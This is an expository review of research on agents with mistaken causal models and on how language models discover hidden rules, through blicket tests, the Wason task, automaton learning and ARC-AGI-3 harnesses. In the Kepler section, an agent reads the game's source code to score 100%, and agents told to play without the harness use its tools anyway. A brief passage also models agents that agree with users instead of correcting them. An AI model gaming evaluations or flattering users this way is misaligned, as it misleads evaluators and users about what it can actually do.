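### Wrong causal graphs

An agent can have all the data it needs and still misread them because it has the causes in the wrong order. Esponda and Pouzo describe a 2016 framework by the economist Ran Spiegler in which an agent fits a mistaken causal graph to correct long-run statistics and then acts on the result.

Suppose a backlog of requests slows a server's responses and also heats its processor, but the agent believes the heat slows the responses. A backlog occurs in half of all minutes, and responses are slow in exactly those minutes. The processor is hot only when there is a backlog and the fan is off. Running the fan therefore cools the processor but never speeds up a response.

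If the fan has been on half the time, the agent's records show that responses are slow in every hot minute and in a third of the cooler ones. Without the fan, half of all minutes are hot, so the agent predicts slow responses in

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3

of them. With the fan no minute is hot, and it predicts slow responses in 1/3. It concludes that the fan halves the number of slow responses. The same records show that responses are slow half the time with the fan on and half the time with it off, but the agent has no reason to make that comparison, because in its graph the fan affects responses only through temperature.

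The agent's behaviour also changes the strength of the illusion. If the fan is almost always on, the agent predicts slow responses about 50% of the time with the fan on and 75% of the time with it off. The imagined benefit shrinks but doesn't disappear. If the fan is always on, there are no hot minutes, so the agent can't estimate what heat does. Spiegler deals with this by assuming that agents occasionally deviate from their plans by accident.

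Experiments can correct some of these mistakes even if the model stays wrong. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an instructor criticises poor performances and praises good ones. The performances are independent of each other and of the feedback, so a better one usually follows a poor one. If the instructor criticises exactly the below-average half, students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and worsen by the same amount after praise. An instructor who ignores this regression to the mean believes that criticism works, and starts to criticise some above-average performances. Choosing between praise and criticism by coin toss would bring both estimated effects to zero.

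### Which false models survive

Agents can also replace their models by copying others. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies a population in which each generation fits its models to data the previous generation produced and then chooses the best action. When everyone uses the same model, the steady states are Berk-Nash equilibria.

The sycophancy example suggests why a better model may fail to spread. Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8, and every agent uses the model with only θ and agrees with users. A newcomer who estimates the two actions separately inherits no data on corrections, so it has no evidence that they would earn more. If a tenth of the previous generation had corrected users, the newcomer would see that corrections succeed 80% of the time, switch to correcting and earn more than the others. Whether the better model has an advantage therefore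 depends on the data produced by agents with the worse one.

A false model can also survive because it does no harm. Esponda and Pouzo describe two people who misunderstand a progressive income tax, under which the rate on extra income rises with income. One believes that the rate on extra income is constant, and estimates it from incomes close to their own. This estimate is right on average for the income they earn, so they work the best amount and would gain nothing from a correct model. The other mistakes the average rate for the rate on extra income. The average rate is lower, so this person works too much and would do better with the first person's model, even though it is also false.

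## Language models that must discover a hidden rule by testing

Unlike a misspecified agent, a language model can write down almost any rule. But it may generate some kinds of rule much sooner than others, and then choose its tests as if the other kinds didn't exist. Researchers study this with puzzles from psychology and computer science in which the model must find a hidden rule by experiment.

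The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket test in 2000 to study causal reasoning in children. Certain objects, called blickets, can switch on a machine's light. Under an OR rule, any one blicket on the machine turns on the light. Under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on it together. The player puts objects on the machine, watches the light, and then says which objects are blickets.

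### What a test can rule out

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and at least one is a blicket. There are seven possible sets of blickets, and each could be combined with either rule, which makes 14 hypotheses. The player tries each object alone, and the light stays off every time. This rules out all seven OR hypotheses, because under an OR rule every blicket turns on the light by itself. It also rules out the three AND hypotheses with only one blicket. Four AND hypotheses remain, in which the blickets are A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three.

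A player who assumes an OR rule concludes from the same results that there are no blickets, and stops.

Information gain measures how much a test reduces the player's uncertainty. If all the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, a result that cuts their number from N to M has a gain of

log₂(N/M)

bits. The three tests above gained log₂(14/4), or 1.8 bits. Before a test, the player can calculate the expected gain by weighting each possible result by its probability. If A and B go on the machine together, the light comes on under one of the four remaining hypotheses, so the expected gain is

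¼ × log₂(4) + ¾ × log₂(4/3) = 0.81 bits.

Putting all three objects on the machine has an expected gain of zero, because all four hypotheses predict that the light will come on.

Yet a player who assumes an OR rule has no reason to run this test, even though it would correct them. The only hypothesis they have left is that there are no blickets, so they expect the light to stay off, and every further test has an expected information gain of zero. Information gain depends on which hypotheses the player considers, so a player who leaves out the right kind of rule can calculate it correctly and still stop testing too early.

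In principle, AND rules are no harder to discover than OR rules. Under an OR rule, a player can find the blickets by trying each object alone on the machine. Under an AND rule, the player can start with every object on the machine and take one away at a time, and the light goes out whenever the missing object is a blicket. But people and language models tend to start with single objects, which identifies an OR rule quickly and leaves several AND rules possible.

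### The bias towards OR rules

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket test into a text game. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemma 3. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model could move one object at a time, up to 32 times, and then had to say whether each object was a blicket. The researchers told the model that there was a hidden rule, but not that it might be AND or OR.

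For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always took the action with the highest expected information gain. It found the blickets in every game and needed about as many actions for AND rules as for OR rules. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with AND rules than with OR rules. The more information a model gained in its tests, the more accurate its answers tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.76). Longer answers tended to be slightly less accurate.

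A model can fail this game by choosing uninformative tests or by drawing the wrong conclusion from informative ones. To separate these causes, GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the ideal explorer's records of eight-object games, which ruled out all but one hypothesis. On AND rules, all the models did better with these records than with records that GPT-4o had collected, so poor tests were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on AND rules than on OR rules, so GPT-4o also had trouble with inference. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned well from good data but sometimes explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random.

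One of the published answers shows such a failure. In that game, objects 2 and 5 were the blickets under an AND rule. GPT-4o wrote that object 2 had switched on the light by itself, which had not happened, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. The incorrectly recalled result fitted an OR rule.

In another game, the blickets were objects 5 and 7, again under an AND rule. By its own account, DeepSeek-R1 had added objects until all eight were on the machine. The light came on when it added the last one, object 7, and went out when it removed that object. These results rule out all but 129 of the 510 possible hypotheses, and object 5 is a blicket in 64 of those that remain. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless decided that object 7 was probably the only blicket. Removing object 5 while object 7 was on the machine would have shown the mistake.

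### Adults, children and language models

GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment that psychologists had run with people. Participants first see a demonstration, which in one version shows clearly that the machine follows an AND rule. They then see new objects on the same machine. Neither D nor E switches on the light alone, but D and F together do. Nobody tries F alone. D is therefore a blicket if the machine follows an AND rule, whereas only F is a blicket if it follows an OR rule.

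An OR rule is a reasonable guess without the demonstration, but the demonstration gives the participant good evidence for an AND rule. Four-year-olds mostly used this evidence, while adults and most of the language models still leaned towards OR. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this explanation.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the comparison. In this study, 102 adults chose their own tests with four objects, whereas adults in the earlier experiments saw a fixed series of results. The researchers also tested six language models, most of them newer than those in the 2025 study. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule.

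| Player | AND rules | OR rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

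Everyone did better on OR rules than on AND rules, but most adults still solved the AND rules, and GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remained below the "top" humans. But they chose those humans for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. In the AND games it solved, GPT-5 needed about as many tests as successful adults did, 10.4 compared with 11.2. Each model played only six different games, four times each, so the model scores are less certain than they would be with 24 different games.

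Another 102 adults watched the tests and results of someone in the active group. On AND rules, 45% identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen those tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the difference must come from how they used it. A third group of 102 proposed tests but received the results of another person's tests, and only 12% identified the right objects. Planning tests therefore did not help unless people saw the results of the tests they had planned.

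### Listing hypotheses before testing them

If a model fails because it rarely considers AND rules, one remedy is to make it write down many hypotheses before it acts. In GX-Chen and colleagues' method, the model writes each hypothesis as a short Python function that predicts whether the light will be on. The software discards duplicates and gives the rest equal weight. The model must then choose actions that will eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and the software removes each hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction.

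In the example with three objects, such a list might contain "A or B", "C alone" and "A and C". If the model tested each object alone and the light never came on, only "A and C" would be left, and the model would have a reason to try a pair. With equal weights, an AND rule that the model considers unlikely counts as much as the OR rule it thought of first.

The researchers tried this with eight objects and between 16 and 96 initial hypotheses. With more hypotheses, the model explored more efficiently and answered more accurately, and it was no longer less accurate on AND rules than on OR rules. Even 96 hypotheses are less than a fifth of the 510 possible ones, so an incomplete list can still improve the choice of tests. But the blicket test's rules are simple enough to fit in one line of code, and GX-Chen and colleagues leave open whether the method works for more complex causal structures.

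### When the rule changes

Naming the possible rules in the instructions may be enough to remove the bias in simple games. When Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, 2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that the rule was either AND or OR, it solved every ordinary game. This doesn't show whether the model would have come up with AND rules on its own.

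The researchers, who work at the company Amigo AI, then made the game harder by changing the rule without warning. At first, for example, A and B together switch on the light. After a set number of successes, the machine instead requires C, D and E together. The researchers compared three versions of the agent over 50 games each. One had only the task description. Another also had a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer. The last version added a monitor, a smaller language model that checked for signs that a reliable rule had stopped working. When the monitor found such signs, the software prompted the agent to investigate whether the rule had changed.

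| Version | Stopped at the moment of the change | Correct in games that continued past the change | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 14% | 73% | 70% |
| With four stages | 28% | 94% | 68% |
| With four stages and the monitor | 6% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that stopped at the moment of the change had seen only the old rule, so its answer fitted all its evidence but counted as wrong. If it stopped earlier, its answer counted as right because the rule had not yet changed. The four stages greatly improved the agent's reasoning about the new rule. They also led it to trigger the change more often and then stop, so its overall accuracy did not improve until the researchers added the monitor.

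In the games that continued past the change, the agent with only the task description gave eight wrong answers, each naming all five objects as blickets. It had noticed that the old rule no longer worked, but it had not worked out which objects it could take away.

After seeing earlier results, the researchers separated out the games that continued past the change, and these games are not a random sample. The comparison of 73% with 94% is therefore weaker evidence than a planned comparison of all games would be. The monitor also depended on human foresight, because the researchers had written a prompt for exactly this kind of surprise, much as someone had to give the server agent a fallback hypothesis.

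Recognising a surprise was not always enough to improve accuracy. In games where the right objects switched on the light only 70% of the time, the monitor correctly flagged chance as a possible cause in 77% of games, but accuracy was 73%, compared with 77% for the agent without any added structure. The four stages gave the agent no method for deciding how often to repeat a test. The full system also did not reliably improve results when the order of the objects mattered.

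### Tests that can only agree

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule the numbers followed. They could propose other triples and learn whether each fitted. Many guessed a rule like "numbers that rise by two" and tested it with triples such as 10, 12, 14. These triples always fitted, because the true rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

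Both rules predict that "yes", so it doesn't change the odds between them, just as the server agent's recoveries after a restart didn't distinguish between its explanations. A triple like 1, 2, 10 would expose the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but still gets a "yes". Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with one's belief.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted this task for eleven language models, none newer than 2025. They count the same model with thinking mode on and off as two models. Each game begins with a triple that fits the hidden rule and at least three others. The model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. It learns whether each triple fits the hidden rule, but not whether its guess is right.

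The researchers measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that broke the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. In Wason's experiment, this ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others. For the language models with ordinary instructions, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that broke it. Their success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

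Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two kinds of instruction that psychologists had developed for people. In one, the model picks a feature of an earlier triple and tests a triple with the opposite feature. For example, after 2, 4, 6, which has equal gaps, it might test a triple with unequal gaps. In the other, the model looks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. A triple that gets a "no" is then an example of the MED rule, which may make the model more inclined to look for such triples. The table gives average success rates.

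| Models | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The models with thinking averaged 56% across both kinds of instruction, up from 42%. The models without thinking gained less from thinking in opposites and did worse when they had to find two rules.

Models that tested against their guesses more often tended to succeed more often, but this doesn't show that confirmation bias is the main cause of failure. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Better reasoning can therefore outweigh a stronger preference for confirming tests.

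### A confirming test can refute a guess

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is a positive test strategy, in which people test cases they expect to fit their rule. This strategy fails in Wason's task because the true rule, that the numbers are in increasing order, is broader than the usual guess, that they rise by two. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the true rule, so testing such triples can't show that the guess is wrong.

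Testing triples that fit the guess works well when the true rule is narrower than the guess. Suppose someone guesses "three even numbers" and the true rule is "three even numbers in increasing order". The triple 6, 4, 2 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. A triple that does not fit the guess, such as 1, 3, 5, would get a no under both rules, so it would not help to choose between them.

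Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are mostly broad. Some are narrow, though. The test set includes "all cube numbers", which only about one in 11,000 possible triples satisfies. A model that starts from −27, 0, 1 might guess "exactly two odd numbers" and try 3, 5, 8. Wason's measure would count this as a confirming test, although the answer would refute the guess. Expected information gain avoids this problem because it depends on whether the remaining hypotheses predict different answers. But calculating it requires a list of hypotheses with probabilities, which is harder to specify for rules about numbers than for three objects on a machine.

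### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also recorded the tests that Qwen3 models chose when instructed to think in opposites, then fine-tuned models to choose similar tests without the instruction. After this training, a model did about as well on new number rules as it had with the instruction. The largest improvement came from training the 8-billion-parameter model on the tests chosen by the 32-billion-parameter one, which almost tripled the smaller model's success rate.

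Training on number rules also improved both the small and the large model's performance on the blicket test, though neither did as well as untrained models that received the instruction during that test. For the larger model, that instruction had raised success from 57% to 86%.

The researchers then gave the models hard mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60%, up from 33% before training. On a second set of problems, it solved 40%, up from 30%. The larger model's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, were small enough to be due to chance.

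In the mathematics test, the researchers supply the evidence against the model's answer, so the model doesn't need to look for it. The improvement suggests that training made the small model more willing to abandon a failed approach, which is useful but different from choosing a good experiment.

### Discovering a hidden automaton

In the blicket and number games, a model can keep a false belief because it gets no feedback that its guess is wrong. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do get this feedback. The agents have to identify a hidden finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a word one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the word at the end. For example, an automaton that accepts every word containing the letter b needs two states, one for "no b so far" and one for "b seen".

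The agent can ask whether the hidden automaton accepts a certain word (a membership query), or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is right (an equivalence query). If the proposal is wrong, the agent receives a counterexample, a word that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. In the example, Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed an automaton that accepts nothing and learned that the hidden one accepts *bba*. It then proposed one that accepts everything and learned that the hidden one rejects *aaa*. Its third proposal, an automaton that accepts only words containing a *b*, was correct.

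Equivalence queries are necessary because membership queries alone can't identify an unknown automaton in finite time, a result that *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) attributes to Edward Moore. However many words the agent has tried, a larger automaton could match the agent's hypothesis on all of them and differ on a longer one. Membership queries are enough if the agent knows the maximum number of states.

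Dana Angluin published an efficient method, L\*, in 1987. It keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a word and a column for each possible ending. Each cell records whether the automaton accepts the combination. If two beginnings have different rows, they must lead to different states. In the example, the empty word and *b* have different rows because the automaton rejects one and accepts the other. When the table is complete, L\* proposes an automaton, and any counterexample reveals a state missing from the table. A newer algorithm, TTT, does the same with less redundant information.

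Menaged and colleagues tested six language models on 80 random automata with two to nine states. Each model could ask at most twice as many questions as the better of the two algorithms had needed. Both algorithms solved every case.

On automata with four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 15%. The three models without reasoning, including GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off, solved none with four or more states. With eight or nine states, no model exceeded 25%, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, it used about 46% more questions than TTT. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 55% of all the automata within the full question limit, but none when it could ask only as many questions as the better algorithm. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025. The other four models are from 2026, but they are not the strongest models of late 2026.

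To find out whether a failed agent had asked the wrong questions or misread the answers, the researchers gave the answers to three standard algorithms that learn from fixed data. A run counted as a reasoning failure if at least one algorithm found the hidden automaton, because the agent had gathered enough evidence but had not used it correctly. If none did, the run counted as a planning failure. Every model had both kinds of failure, but the weaker models mostly failed at planning, while the stronger ones had relatively more reasoning failures.

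This division is useful but approximate. Several automata may fit the same answers, and a standard algorithm may pick the right one because it prefers small automata. The evidence was then enough for that algorithm, but it did not rule out every alternative. An algorithm can also miss an automaton that a better algorithm would find in the same data.

The agents' questions are more direct evidence of poor reasoning. Menaged and colleagues counted a question as uninformative if the agent had already asked it, or if it proposed an automaton that contradicted an earlier answer. The classical algorithms never ask such questions. The language models asked more of them as the games went on, and after about 60 steps, about 20% of the questions from even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were uninformative. So these agents sometimes returned to a hypothesis that earlier answers had already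 ruled out.

The harness, the software that runs the agent, may partly explain this. At every step it gave the model the full list of earlier questions and answers but deleted the model's earlier reasoning. L\* records in its table which states it has already told apart, but the model had to work this out again from the list each time, and the task grew with every question.

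## Language models in games without instructions

The agents in the automaton test knew what kind of rule they were looking for and were told when a proposal was wrong. Players get neither kind of help in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small computer games without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time. Depending on the game, the actions include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

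The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. Random play sometimes wins the first, and later levels add new mechanisms or combine earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight. It published 25 games and keeps 110 private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

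The score compares an agent's actions with a person's. If a typical successful player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, and an unfinished level scores zero. The agent can think and compute as much as it likes between actions, but every experiment in the game costs it part of its score.

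### A level won with a false theory

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs from spring 2026 by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus wrongly believed that a click teleports the active character. Level 1 could be completed despite this mistake, and Opus finished it in 37 actions. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus turned its theory into a rule of clicking each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

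Opus scored 2.04% on this game. Since ka59 has seven levels, level 1 counts for 1/(1 + 2 + … + 7) = 1/28 of the total score, or 3.6%. Opus therefore earned 57% of the available score for level 1, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Someone who looked only at level 1 would have concluded that Opus understood the game fairly well.

Opus had no reason to doubt its theory when it won level 1. It had one in level 2, where clicking the targets didn't complete the level, but it still assumed that clicking was the answer. In another game, ar25, Opus recognised the correct mechanism, mirrored movement, by its fourth step and won level 1. At step 227 it discovered that it could move the mirror's axis in level 2, but it then began making up rules about punching holes.

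The most common failure in the 160 runs was learning what an action does but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus knew by its sixth step that one key rotates a container and another pours or dips paint, but it never planned to turn the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern. Opus and GPT-5.5 also mistook new games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching a key to a goal, as the arcade game Breakout.

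Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right one but didn't commit to it. In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly described the two outlines and the second character but never based a plan on them. In ar25, it named the mirror effect, then kept returning to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus resembles the server agent that was sure restarts help, and GPT-5.5 resembles the one that never settled the question. This contrast may be partly an artefact of how the reasoning was collected. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysts used separate runs designed to draw out more explicit descriptions of the game, which may well have led it to mention more theories. The analysis also gives examples rather than counts, so we can't tell how often either model failed in its typical way.

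### Scores since the spring

On the private games that the Foundation uses to test commercial models, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Newer models have scored far higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

Part of this rise comes from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter.

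An agent that loses its reasoning after each turn has to rebuild its causal model from the board and its notes, much as the automaton agents had to work out again which states they had already distinguished. This may have caused some of the failures in the spring. But the models also improved greatly. With the standard harness, the score rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing scores across the two harnesses, as many reports did when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

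With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a model has understood a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they could win.

### Writing the rules as a program

Earlier in the year, several researchers had already built a remedy for errors like the one in ka59. It makes the agent's causal model explicit enough for software to test:

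1. The agent writes its theory of the game as a program that takes a board and an action and returns the next board.
2. The software runs this program on every transition recorded so far and compares the results with what happened. If any of them differ, the agent revises the program.
3. The agent searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that wins the level.
4. It carries out the sequence in the real game, with a prediction for each action. At the first wrong prediction it stops and returns to step 1.

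Suppose the program contains the rule that a click teleports the active character. The program then predicts that the character's old position will be empty after a click. If the next board still shows the character there, the check fails, even if the click helped win the level. The agent can therefore detect the error without losing first. One counterexample is enough to reject the program, whereas a neural simulator usually needs many examples before its predictions change.

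Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tried this on the 25 public games in May 2026, with one playthrough of each. GPT-5.5 completed 15 games and scored 58.12%, while GPT-5.4 completed eight and scored 41.29%. On ka59, GPT-5.5 completed all seven levels and scored 100%. GPT-5.4 completed six levels but used so many actions that it scored only 9%.

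A program can pass the check on past transitions and still be a poor theory. In the extreme case, it could simply list the result of every recorded board and action, which would match the whole record but predict nothing about new situations. Rodionov therefore also prompted the agent repeatedly to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules.

GPT-5.5 took 1,586 actions in the game dc22 without completing a level. It scored 58% on ft09, where the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100%. Rodionov suggests that agents may commit to a wrong program too early and then keep refining it instead of considering another. To prevent this, Rodionov proposed that an agent maintain several rival programs and choose actions for which they predict different results, but did not test the idea.

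### Which parts of the remedy help

A second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compares four versions of an agent to separate the effects of the method's parts. The first keeps only a written description of the game, although it may still run small scripts. The second must also maintain a program, the third must also simplify that program regularly, and the fourth must also check it against all recorded boards. The table gives average scores on the public games, in percent.

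| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Writing a program did not help by itself. In three of the four rows, the agent with a program did worse than the one with only a text. The version that also checked its program scored highest in every row, but in two of them it led the version without the check by less than two points. These small leads are weak evidence because each version played each game only once and scores vary a lot between runs. The version with the check also started with ready-made templates and used far more computation. A stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any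 part of the method.

The study barely tested the last step of the remedy, which is to stop a plan at the first wrong prediction. The fourth version had software for this in its workspace, but the instructions never mentioned it.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, the version with checks completed every public level at the two highest reasoning-effort settings. At the highest setting, the text-only version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Strong models may adopt similar methods without being told to. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code in a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for the maze, the fighting and the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. Requiring a program therefore seems to help most when the model is too weak to track the rules carefully on its own, or has less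 time to reason.

### Rules the agent has never seen at work

Checking a program against the record can't reveal a mechanism that the agent has never triggered. If the agent never clicks on a grey block, a program that treats grey blocks as scenery will match every recorded transition.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, give the agent a reason to click on it. Their system keeps a program and a text, and also counts what each action has done to each type of object in each situation. It then gives each combination a priority for further testing:

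1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of trials).

If the agent has clicked a grey block once and it disappeared, the priority is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. After nine clicks with the same result, the priority falls to 0.1. If the block disappeared five times and stayed four times, the priority is 0.5 again. The games contain no chance, so a mixed record means the result depends on something the agent hasn't taken into account, such as the colour of a neighbouring block.

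This system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 1.5% to 78.4%, and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. When Courtis and colleagues removed the counts and priorities, Opus's score fell to 58.2%, and it completed 12 games instead of 20. Choosing some actions at random did not make up for their removal. These games can have thousands of possible clicks, most of which do nothing.

In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Their programs described almost all the effects they had discovered, 99.9% for the full system and 96.4% for the reduced one. Courtis and colleagues conclude that the reduced system failed because it gathered less evidence, not because it modelled the evidence badly. The counts exaggerate the difference in evidence, since an agent that gets stuck early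 never sees the objects in later levels. But in the game g50t, the reduced system completed no levels, and about a third of its action sequences were repeats.

### A perfect score on familiar games

*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness of the same name in which Claude Opus 5 wrote and checked programs for all 25 public games and scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.97%.

These scores don't measure how well the system would do on unseen games, because Wu developed the harness on the same 25 games. The agent could also explore at length and then write its solution as a list of actions, which the software replayed for the score. The scored levels took 7,292 actions, while the logs of the whole campaign contain at least 13,688. The official test counts every action from the first look at a game and stops the agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

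The Foundation's tests illustrate why it never reports scores on public games as official results. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, and the Foundation then tried the harnesses on other games. In one setting, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

It is also unclear how much of the 100% score comes from the harness. Wu tried to measure this by having six agents play without it, but all six found its tools on the same computer and used them. Wu reports that an ordinary coding agent with an 11-line prompt reached 96.2% on the public games. In an earlier test, an agent read the source code of the game it was playing and scored 100% without modelling the game. Wu discarded that run, and a clean run scored 46.91%.

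Kepler's check on predictions can also miss errors. If the program crashes or predicts nothing for an action, the agent gets a warning but the action goes ahead. A plan based on a false theory can therefore continue if the theory makes no predictions about the part of the board where it is wrong.

### 410 million configurations and a missing rule

For most of Wu's project, the agent could not solve one game, sp80. In it, the player releases a drop that spreads around obstacles along a branching path and fills yellow goals. After each action, once everything had stopped moving, the agent received the board as text and the number of animation frames, but not the frames themselves.

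In its longest run, the agent completed five of the six levels with the highest possible score, then spent days on the last one. According to its notes, its program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded transitions, or 99.7%. The agent attributed the other 15 to how the game signals that an attempt is over. It reported searching about 410 million configurations inside the program without finding one that would win. Nineteen sessions that shared their notes and programs failed on this level.

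Wu then let the agent see the animation frames, which showed a rule the program lacked about how the drop is deflected. The agent added the rule and completed the level, taking 57 actions in its final attempt.

The program evaluated all 410 million configurations with the same incomplete rules, so a longer search could not have supplied the missing rule. The error also prevented its own correction, as did the warehouse robot's belief that it would slip on the ramp. The program predicted that every candidate would fail, so the agent had no reason to try a winning one in the real game, which would have exposed the missing rule.

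Even with a match of 99.7%, the program could miss the one thing that mattered, just as the model that predicted 99.5% of the pixels left out the fireball.

The case doesn't show that an agent needs pictures to find the rule. The animation frame counts, which the agent had all along, also contained clues. The successful session had inherited everything the earlier ones had learned, and Wu ran no matching session without the frames. However, a later run that started from scratch with the frames also found the solution.

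### Timing the repair

Wu proposes measuring failures like this one by their missing-mechanic latency. It runs from the first recorded prediction that turns out wrong to a repaired program that has passed a test, and it includes the actions and computation used in between. Suppose a prediction fails at action 400, and at action 460 the agent has a program that explains the result and correctly predicts new ones. The latency is 60 actions plus the computation. In sp80, it would have included days of computation. The final score doesn't reflect this latency, because it counts only actions and, in Wu's set-up, only those of the last attempt.

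An agent would score better on this measure by investigating a failed prediction than by searching harder under the same rules. Wu hasn't yet applied the measure across games, and it would miss some errors. Opus won level 1 of ka59 without making any recorded predictions, so the timing would never have started. A program that predicts only the settled board can't make a wrong prediction about an animation. An agent could also end the timing early by adding a special case for the one transition it got wrong, so the test of the repair has to include new situations.

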